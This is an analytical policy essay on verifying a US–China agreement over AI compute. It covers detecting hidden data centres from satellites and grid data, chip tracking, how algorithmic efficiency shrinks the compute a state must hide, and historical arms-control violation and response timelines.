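Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a lot for a private group working mostly from public sources, but it isn't a detection rate for hidden sites, which would offer fewer clues. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or somebody else's list. In one search, it knew from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its staff looked through images of one county, saw freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

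Researchers disagree about how well satellites would do without them. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large data centres without knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. Their estimate relies on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

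A detection rate is also of little use without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are hidden data centres, and a classifier finds all five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The classifier would produce about 2,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 400 would be real. An intelligence agency could check 2,000 buildings against other evidence, but if the agreement allowed ten surprise inspections a year, the agency would need very good evidence to choose which to inspect.

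Grid data could narrow the search for hidden data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest checking a state's declared data centres against information about its electricity network to look for omissions. But a list of a country's biggest power users is also a useful list of targets. The paper says a secure computation might compare the two sides' information without revealing it. Even then, badly chosen questions could expose the network's structure, and the answers could reveal how much a rival's spies already knew.

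### What else uses 150 megawatts

Large, steady loads are common in heavy industry. An aluminium smelter drawing 150 megawatts, fairly small for a smelter, would produce about 94,000 tonnes a year at about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. A little under half of that electricity goes into separating the metal from its ore, and the rest leaves as heat. Smelters also have very long buildings and need nearly two tonnes of alumina per tonne of metal, so analysts can check a site's claimed purpose against its alumina deliveries.

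Steelworks are easier to distinguish from data centres. An electric steel mill that makes 2.6 million tonnes a year might average 150 megawatts, but its furnace draws full power while it melts a batch of scrap and very little while the crew empties and refills it. The metal and slag are also well over 1,000°C, while a data centre's cooling equipment is seldom much hotter than the air on a warm day.

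Bitcoin mines look much more like AI data centres, because they also turn almost all their electricity into heat and often run around the clock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Mines usually lack the rows of backup generators that data centres have, because a miner can tolerate stopping during a power cut. But a lack of generators isn't a dependable clue, and a mine can become an AI site, as Galaxy's Helios campus in Texas did.

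Ordinary data centres are the hardest facilities to tell apart from AI data centres, because they have the same generators, substations and chillers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than four-fifths of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen, but a typical data centre in a satellite image may still contain few accelerators or none. Analysts could also overlook a building that does contain them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium accelerators.

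Harack and colleagues point out that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre would not show what its machines are computing. For an exposure agreement, though, inspectors would only have to establish whether the building contains accelerators and roughly how many, which they can do by walking in and looking. Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal few secrets, because a person in a data hall can see little besides the layout, equipment and cables. Governments might still refuse visits if the building also served their armed forces or intelligence agencies.

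### Detectability at 150, 15 and 1.5 megawatts

The table compares three H100 sites, assuming that nobody is deliberately hiding them. The home counts are based on Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies around a million American homes, and the chiller counts are based on the earlier estimate for Colossus 2.

| | 150 MW | 15 MW | 1.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
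| American homes with the same demand | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Large chillers needed | about 80 | about 8 | 1 |
| Comparable users | Small smelter, large steel mill | Paper mill, large university campus | Hospital, large hotel |
| Satellite images | Conspicuous, though the purpose may be unclear | Usually recognisable | Looks ordinary |
| Grid data | Among a region's largest users | One of many industrial users | Lost among thousands of similar users |

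A 15-megawatt site stands out because it has unusually large cooling equipment for a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and would commonly have large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site of around 1 megawatt can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or a hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

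Deliberate concealment makes hidden compute harder to detect from its power use and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

Splitting a large cluster among many buildings could make each site too small to detect. If the reference cluster were split among 50 buildings, each would use about 3 megawatts, slightly less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Better chips would also make the cluster harder to detect by reducing its power use. At the rate of improvement given earlier, the power it needs would fall from roughly 100 megawatts with GB200s to 15 megawatts in about four years.

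Building a data center underground hides its halls but not the lorry loads of rubble, the power lines or the heat outlet. If the heat goes into the sea or a large river, the warm patch may be small and easy to mistake for a factory's outflow.

Nearby industry can mask a cluster's power use and waste heat. A gas-fired station that generates 1,000 megawatts at 40 per cent efficiency gives off 1,500 megawatts of waste heat. A reference cluster next door would add only a tenth to that, and the station's output may vary by more than this in a day. The cluster's chillers and buildings would still be visible, but among other industrial equipment.

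### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Because of these limits, several verification researchers would rather track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a site with 5,000 H100s would draw only about 6 megawatts, too little to reveal it. Searching for data centres would also lead inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Chip production, by contrast, depends on fewer than 20 factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement, less robust than whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

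A chip can also be identified after it is moved. Harack and colleagues describe a register that would give each accelerator a unique identifier and record its owner. If inspectors visited only rarely, a dab of glue mixed with glitter might be enough to identify a chip, because the glitter dries in a random pattern that they can photograph and compare later.

Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, or about ten reference clusters if each chip counts as one H100. Even for the traced chips, knowing the owner doesn't reveal the location, which is what an exposure agreement is about.

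The argument for tracking chips comes from proposals to limit AI training, where a few thousand hidden accelerators could matter. The parties to an exposure agreement would mainly fear a hidden cluster large enough to matter after a strike, and satellites and grid data are best at finding a single site of that size. If a state divided the cluster among dozens of buildings, those methods would probably fail, and a chip count might be the only way to detect that chips were missing.

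*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and construction, and each kind of monitoring would make the other more effective. If 100,000 H100s were missing from a chip register, inspectors would know to look for up to 150 megawatts of unexplained load, at one site or spread across many, though chips still in their boxes would draw no power.

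## How more efficient algorithms shrink the compute a state must hide

Searching for 150 megawatts of unexplained load makes sense only if a state still needs 100,000 H100s to match what a cluster of that size can do today. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer accelerators, so the cluster that inspectors need to look for gets smaller every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a common estimate, then in three years a 6-megawatt site could do what the 150-megawatt cluster does today.

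### Efficiency, chips, budgets and prices

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of AI capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) lists better model designs, better procedures for adjusting a model's weights, and better software as sources of improvement. Better training data also reduces the compute needed.

Other trends are easy to confuse with more efficient algorithms. Chips also improve, by about 1.3 times a year in computation per dollar, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and by 1.6 times in computation per watt. Spending on compute is growing four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A bigger budget buys more compute but doesn't reduce the amount that a given capability requires. Prices can also fall simply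 because companies compete harder.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that "effective" training compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. Computation itself accounts for about 4.5-fold growth, which leaves a two- to threefold gain from algorithms. Anthropic's informal estimate adds another threefold gain from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. A state with a fixed hidden cluster would get the algorithmic gains but not the growth in computation.

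### The formula applied to the reference cluster

For a training run of fixed length:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency factor)ᵗ

If the accelerators stay the same, the power needed falls in proportion to the compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the power needed falls from the reference cluster's 150 megawatts to 50 after one year (150 ÷ 3), 17 after two (150 ÷ 9) and 6 after three (150 ÷ 27).

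| Yearly efficiency factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 MW | 38 MW | 19 MW |
| 3 | 50 MW | 17 MW | 6 MW |
| 10 | 15 MW | 1.5 MW | 150 kW |
| 60 | 2.5 MW | 42 kW | 0.7 kW |

At the threefold rate, the state would need 3,700 H100s after three years, or about seven lorry loads instead of 190. The site would drop below 10 megawatts after about two and a half years at this rate, 14 months at the tenfold rate, and nearly four years at the twofold rate. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed data centre above that size.

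The formula stops being believable at the extremes. If algorithms became 60 times more efficient each year, then after three years half an H100 would do the work that took 100,000 at the start. Even a tenfold yearly gain would leave only 100 H100s. Holding a trillion-parameter model during training takes 200, so the model would have to be much smaller by then.

Better chips would shrink the site further. If computation per watt also rose by a factor of 1.6 each year, the site in the threefold case would need 31, 6.5 and 1.4 megawatts in successive years. A state relying on accelerators it hid years earlier would miss that gain, but it could still install new training software on them. Its stockpile would then become more capable than when it was hidden, even as it fell behind newer chips.

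### Estimates of the training rate

The threefold figure comes mainly from Ho and colleagues. They compared more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly factor of between 5.3 and 1.8.

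*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates more directly by finding later models that matched an earlier one with less training compute. It also measures how much the capability achieved with a fixed amount of training compute rose each year. These yearly gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4, so individual comparisons can differ sixteenfold.

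Part of the difficulty is that training runs grew while algorithms improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains depend on scale. Extrapolating from experiments, it attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they later learned to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. If this is right, the formula overstates how much a covert project gains from new methods, because the project would be using them on an ever smaller cluster.

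Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a small scale by training models with different combinations of the public recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. But their largest runs used a fifty-thousandth as much computation as Covenant-72B. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible.

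The highest estimate, 60× per year, is for "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached (Scher, 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*). A covert project would be doing something close to this, and latecomers can train on text written by stronger models. However, the rate for some capability levels in the same data was only 16× to 26× per year, and a commenter on the post says the method produces an overestimate.

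AI companies probably know more than outsiders about how quickly algorithms are improving. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculate them by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 when the training run also grows threefold, and by 2.5 when it stays the same size. A covert project with constant compute might therefore get most of the reported gain, but one that cut its compute tenfold could lose much more of it.

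It seems reasonable to plan for algorithms becoming two to ten times more efficient each year. Threefold is a fair middle figure for pretraining, and a rate near tenfold is plausible if post-training gains are as large as Anthropic informally estimates.

### Falling prices and falling loss

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a much faster trend. For Epoch AI, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, ranging from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

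The falling price of running models doesn't show how fast training becomes more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price for a given performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes this to economic forces and better hardware as well as algorithms. Some companies also sell at a loss.

Even without those effects, the price of running a model can fall because its developer used more compute to train it. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were their only expense, because a small model costs less to run each time it answers. Patel and Han say that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as would be efficient for training alone.

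If a state copies a model's weights, the compute needed to run the model matters more than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Training those models still required a much larger cluster.

Another new measure is pretraining loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

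Loss also falls when a company simply uses more compute, so the figures don't show that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime, which would make the jump a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test used a small amount of text, and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the scores. The figures are a good reason to doubt that the old threefold rate still holds, but they don't establish a new rate.

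Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) covers 19 open models released over 18 months. Among models with equal loss, capability rose 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models overall. A covert project could therefore make progress by improving an old model, even if it never pretrained a better one.

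### Fixed capability or relative position?

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that efficiency gains will eventually make controls on compute ineffective. If the compute needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model keeps falling, small unmonitored clusters will at some point be enough, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card would be.

The opposing argument is that a state's rivals can use better algorithms too, on far more hardware:

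relative strength = (hidden compute × its efficiency) ÷ (open compute × its efficiency)

If both projects use the same algorithms, efficiency gains help them equally and only the difference in hardware matters. If many of these gains depend on scale, the larger project's lead is even greater than its hardware advantage.

Both arguments can apply to the same project. Suppose a state has hidden 20,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the earlier estimate for a competent diversion effort, and that a dangerous capability requires 100,000 today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hidden cluster could reach that capability in about 18 months. Suppose also that a rival starts with an open site of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2 in June 2026, and triples its compute every year. By the time the covert project reaches today's capability, the rival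 has 275 times as much compute as the project, up from 55 times at the start.

The fixed level matters more when a model is dangerous regardless of what anybody else has, such as one that could help its owner design a new pathogen or one that its developers couldn't control. A rival's better model might help with defence but couldn't guarantee it. Relative position matters more for military or economic advantage. An AI system that finds flaws in computer networks is much less useful against a country whose own, better system has already found and fixed the flaws in its networks.

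An exposure agreement is mainly meant to prevent dominance, so a hidden project should usually be judged by how it compares with the open ones. In ordinary times, the open projects' lead is reassuring. A pause would weaken that reassurance by stopping their progress, and a strike would remove most of it because the rival might have little compute left to match the hidden chips. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what 180,000 can do today.

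The threat of a strike could also weaken the lead of open projects. Under MAIM, that threat should deter a state with a huge exposed site from starting an intelligence recursion there. A covert project wouldn't face the same threat while it stayed hidden. If a fixed level of capability is enough to start a recursion, the covert project could reach that level years after the open ones and still be the first to start one.

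### Who gets the new algorithms

The efficiency terms cancel only if the covert project learns what the open projects know. It can use published work, including the recipes and datasets that Patel and Han tested and the low-communication training methods that would help a state disperse its accelerators.

Leading companies keep much of the rest to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI hesitated even to publish its loss figures, because they show competitors where the company stands.

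Commercial secrecy barely hinders a government that can order its own companies to hand over their methods. It is a bigger obstacle for a state whose companies are behind, because that state would have to steal the methods or rediscover them. Secrecy is therefore probably a bigger problem now for a Chinese covert project than for an American one. If an agreement opened up AI research so that each side could check the other, it would also spread the methods that a covert project needs.

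AI-run research could speed up this process. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is instead getting the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. If Cotra is right and algorithmic efficiency speeds up as much as overall progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because two years of progress would fit into one. The reference cluster would then shrink to 17 megawatts in a year.

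A covert project could run such research itself, since thousands of AI agents need only a few racks, but the size of its cluster would limit its experiments. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. A small hidden site could run many small trials, but it would have more trouble discovering methods that help only in very large runs. A project cut off from its country's open laboratories would therefore probably fall behind them, though it could still approach a fixed level of capability.

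### How quickly fixed limits go out of date

Suppose negotiators set a limit on unregistered compute just below what some dangerous capability requires. The limit becomes too loose by a given factor after:

years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly efficiency factor)

The table gives the time until a limit is twice as high as it should be. A limit in megawatts reaches that point sooner than one in H100-equivalents, because better chips also do more computation per watt.

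| Yearly efficiency factor | Limit in H100-equivalents | Limit in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 3 months |

To keep a limit on accelerators within a factor of two of the dangerous amount, negotiators would have to revise it every eight months at the threefold rate and every four months at the tenfold rate. They could revise it less often by starting lower. A limit set at a tenth of the dangerous amount would last about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate, but it would cover many more owners from the beginning.

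*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar example, in which about 1,000 H100s can do the work of 10,000 after two years, and concludes that monitoring would have to widen. The registration threshold of 200 H100-equivalents discussed earlier would have to fall to 22 after two years and to 7 after three, fewer than in one eight-accelerator server. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall below two within two years. By then inspectors could visit only a small fraction of the registered owners.

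If the parties care only about relative position, they could define the limit as a share of the largest open site. Better algorithms wouldn't make that limit outdated, and the permitted number of accelerators could rise as open sites grew. But a relative limit wouldn't protect against a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, and it would fail after a strike, when the open sites it refers to might no longer exist.

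The parties could also agree to lower the limit on a schedule, which would spare them a new negotiation every few months. They would have to choose a rate, though, and the companies with the best evidence about it have commercial reasons to keep that evidence private. If the schedule assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was tenfold, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years.

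## How long rivals take to confirm a violation and act on it

Even an up-to-date limit on compute restrains a state only if the state expects to suffer for breaking it. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?". Governments were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they had neglected how they would respond to one. He argued that a state that expects its rivals to find out may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

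A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had sorted the possible consequences into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps that restore what would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go further. The 1961 essay argues that world opinion would do little to deter cheating because people forget quickly. It argues that restoration alone would probably not deter anyone either, because a cheater who risks only a return to the position before the agreement can reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country must be visibly ready to spend more on arms and to risk a more intense military competition.

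Under an exposure agreement, restoration would mean the rival burying its own data centres too. The earlier estimates put the time needed to place one reference cluster in new halls at 18 months to four years. A rival that began digging only after confirming a breach would therefore remain exposed long after the cheater was safe.

### From the first sign to the effect

Detection time is how long rivals take to notice a first sign of a violation, such as an image of lorries at a data centre, and then confirm it. Response time includes making the political decision to act, preparing a countermeasure, and waiting for it to take effect. Some of these stages can overlap. For example, officers can prepare an attack while ministers are still debating it.

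The amount of evidence needed for a "confident" finding is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Two governments with the same satellite images could likewise reach a confident finding months apart.

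### Five cases with dates

The table covers five well-documented cases. The Soviet missiles in Cuba defied a public American warning rather than a treaty, but the case went through the same stages as the others.

| Case | Start | Detection | Public accusation | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Equipment near San Cristóbal, 17–18 September 1962 | 15 October 1962 | 22 October 1962 | Soviet promise to withdraw, 28 October 1962 |
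| Krasnoyarsk radar | Construction, 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | Formal finding, January 1984 | Work stopped, October 1987; promise to dismantle, September 1989 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Flight tests, late 2000s | First concerns by 2008 | July 2014 | None; the treaty ended in August 2019 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Construction, about 2001 | By August 2002 | August 2002 | Suspension, October 2003; sabotage, 2009–2010; bombing, June 2025 |
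| Syrian reactor | Construction, about 2001 | March 2007 | April 2008 | Air strike, 6 September 2007 |

The United States responded fastest in the Cuban case. Soviet and Cuban leaders secretly agreed in July to install missiles in Cuba, according to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, and on 4 September President Kennedy publicly warned against offensive weapons there. The United States then caused much of the delay in finding the missiles. On 10 September, senior officials worried that Cuban air defences would shoot down a U-2 spy plane, according to *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005). They replaced a planned flight over the island with four lower-risk ones, which missed the west and much of the interior. Bad weather then delayed the flights. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected missiles since August, but leading experts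 on the Soviet Union disagreed.

In the Cuban missile crisis, detection took about twice as long as the response. Missile equipment stood near San Cristóbal for four weeks before analysts identified it. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine a week later, ships began turning back within two days, and on 28 October the Soviet Union promised to remove the missiles.

Confirming and acting on the Soviet Union's violation at Krasnoyarsk took years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because a large radar further inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union built one in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border. Its tallest building was about 82 metres high, yet American intelligence needed a year or more to find it. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber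 and Guthe, 2018) notes that analysts had no reason to make that region a priority.

Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was operating. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Soviet officials admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty. A state could offer the same defence for an empty hall with 150 megawatts of power, since nobody could prove its purpose until the accelerators arrived.

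The United States kept demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, but it threatened few consequences. In March 1987 the Reagan administration called compliance with existing agreements essential for any new ones, but it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. The Soviet Union had halted construction of the radar in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In July 1988, U.S. military chiefs and the State Department opposed calling the radar a "material breach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Mikhail Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take the radar down unconditionally, but the first evidence that work had begun came in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

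One case under the INF Treaty itself was slower and less successful. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2018) describes how Russia tested the 9M729 to long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia also tested it to less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

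According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials had concerns about Russia's compliance by 2008, told Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014. Russia denied the violation and kept asking how the United States had found out, but better proof would have revealed more about American sources. Russia apparently began deploying the disputed missile in December 2016, a year before the United States announced economic measures and research on a missile of its own. In August 2019, five years after the public accusation, the United States left the treaty. This was restoration in Iklé's sense, since it freed the United States to build similar missiles but removed none of Russia's.

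Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows how hard it can be to say when a violation began. An exiled Iranian opposition group exposed the site in August 2002, and international inspectors visited the following February. Iran argued that it had not yet had to declare the plant, because its inspection rules required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment but resumed in 2006, and the United Nations imposed its first sanctions that December. In 2009 and 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and continued enriching.

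Israel bombed a Syrian reactor six months after learning that it was being built, and the first sign of the project had come years earlier. Officials quoted by 6abc said the United States had learned in 2003 that North Korea was helping Syria with a nuclear project. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012) describes how Israeli agents copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was in Vienna in early March 2007. On 8 March they told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that Syria was months from finishing a reactor, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel had never admitted to the 2007 air strike deep inside Syria*. Israel shared the finding with Washington in April (Brookings, *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*). President Bush telephoned in early July to say he preferred to try diplomacy first (Hudson Institute, *Red Light Green Light*). Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September.

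The public accusation came last. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States kept its intelligence secret for seven months to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating. It did not publish its case until the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008). The time before a public accusation is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a government can act.

### Why some responses took days and others years

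The two fastest responses had deadlines. The missiles in Cuba were nearly ready to fire, and the Syrian reactor was months from completion, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material. The radar and the 9M729 had no date after which waiting would clearly be a mistake. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, even said the 9M729 would not give Russia a significant military advantage. An exposure agreement would have a deadline, the day enough accelerators are out of reach, but rivals would have to estimate it.

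The violator's ability to retaliate also mattered. At Krasnoyarsk and in the INF case, a nuclear power had put the prohibited equipment on its own territory, and the United States never came close to attacking it. Israel had much less to fear from Syria. The United States did confront a nuclear power within days over Cuba, but it could do so at sea, near its own coast. Neither the United States nor China could put a naval quarantine around a data centre deep inside the other's territory. The slow cases are therefore probably a better guide to an American-Chinese dispute, unless both governments come to see a hidden cluster as a threat to their survival.

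Koch and colleagues compared Krasnoyarsk with German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it. Krasnoyarsk was also the only peaceful success and the only purely bilateral case. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between two powers, but less so if enforcement requires help from every country that rents out accelerators.

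The table leaves out violations that were never found, so the true average detection time must be longer than it suggests, perhaps much longer. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975, and Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If he hadn't defected, they might have gone on underestimating it for years. The response times are also biased, because governments that quietly decide to ignore a breach leave few records for historians to find.

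### The same stages for AI

The estimates below are for a rival that discovers accelerators leaving a declared site and responds with missiles. A prepared rival has frequent satellite images, inspectors who can visit within days, forces in position, and a government that has already decided what counts as a breach. An unprepared rival relies on ordinary intelligence gathering and has no plan for responding to a breach.

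| Stage | Prepared rival | Unprepared rival |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 1–2 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Confident finding | 1–2 weeks | 2–12 months |
| Political decision | 1–4 weeks | 3–24 months |
| Preparation | Up to 2 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Effect | About a day | About a day |
| Total | 3–10 weeks | 7–42 months |

Detection accounts for 2 to 4 weeks of the prepared rival's total and 3 to 15 months of the unprepared rival's. These estimates are judgements loosely based on the historical cases. The low end comes from Cuba, where analysts identified the missiles within a day or so of the photographs and Kennedy decided within a week. Attacking a nuclear power's own territory is a graver step than a quarantine, so even a well-prepared government might need a month. The unprepared rival's range draws on the Syrian case, where the response took six months, and on slower cases. It has no true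 upper limit, because a government may never act.

Other routes to breakout would change the first two stages most. A new construction site or a stock of undeclared chips could go unrecognised for much longer, and a state could finish copying model weights before its rivals saw any sign. Daley writes that discovering a training run after its owner has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with penalties that increase in steps.

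A right to challenge would save the most time in the middle of the process. Suppose a declared site suddenly looks cold, and the agreement lets the rival send inspectors within five days. If they find the racks there, the alarm is over. If the owner refuses entry, the refusal is itself evidence, and the rival government has a clear event to show its ministers and allies. It is much easier to establish whether a particular rack is in a particular hall than to establish a building's purpose, which the two sides argued about for years in the Krasnoyarsk case.

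### Protest, sanctions, sabotage and missiles

Once governments are confident that a violation has occurred, they can choose among several main responses, which differ in speed, in how much damage they do, and in whether that damage is reversible.

| Response | Preparation | Reversibility | Risk of retaliation | Effect on many or buried sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | Days | Complete | Low | Covers every site, but stops none |
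| Sanctions | Weeks to months, then months or years to hurt | Mostly reversible | Moderate, mainly economic | Independent of depth and number; can't remove chips already in place |
| Cyber sabotage prepared in advance | Months or years beforehand, then hours or days | Partial; damaged hardware needs replacing | Moderate | Can spread across linked sites and reach buried ones, unless the owner isolates them |
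| Missile attack | Days or weeks with forces in place | None | High, up to nuclear war | Weakens as sites multiply; poor against deep halls, better against their power and cooling |

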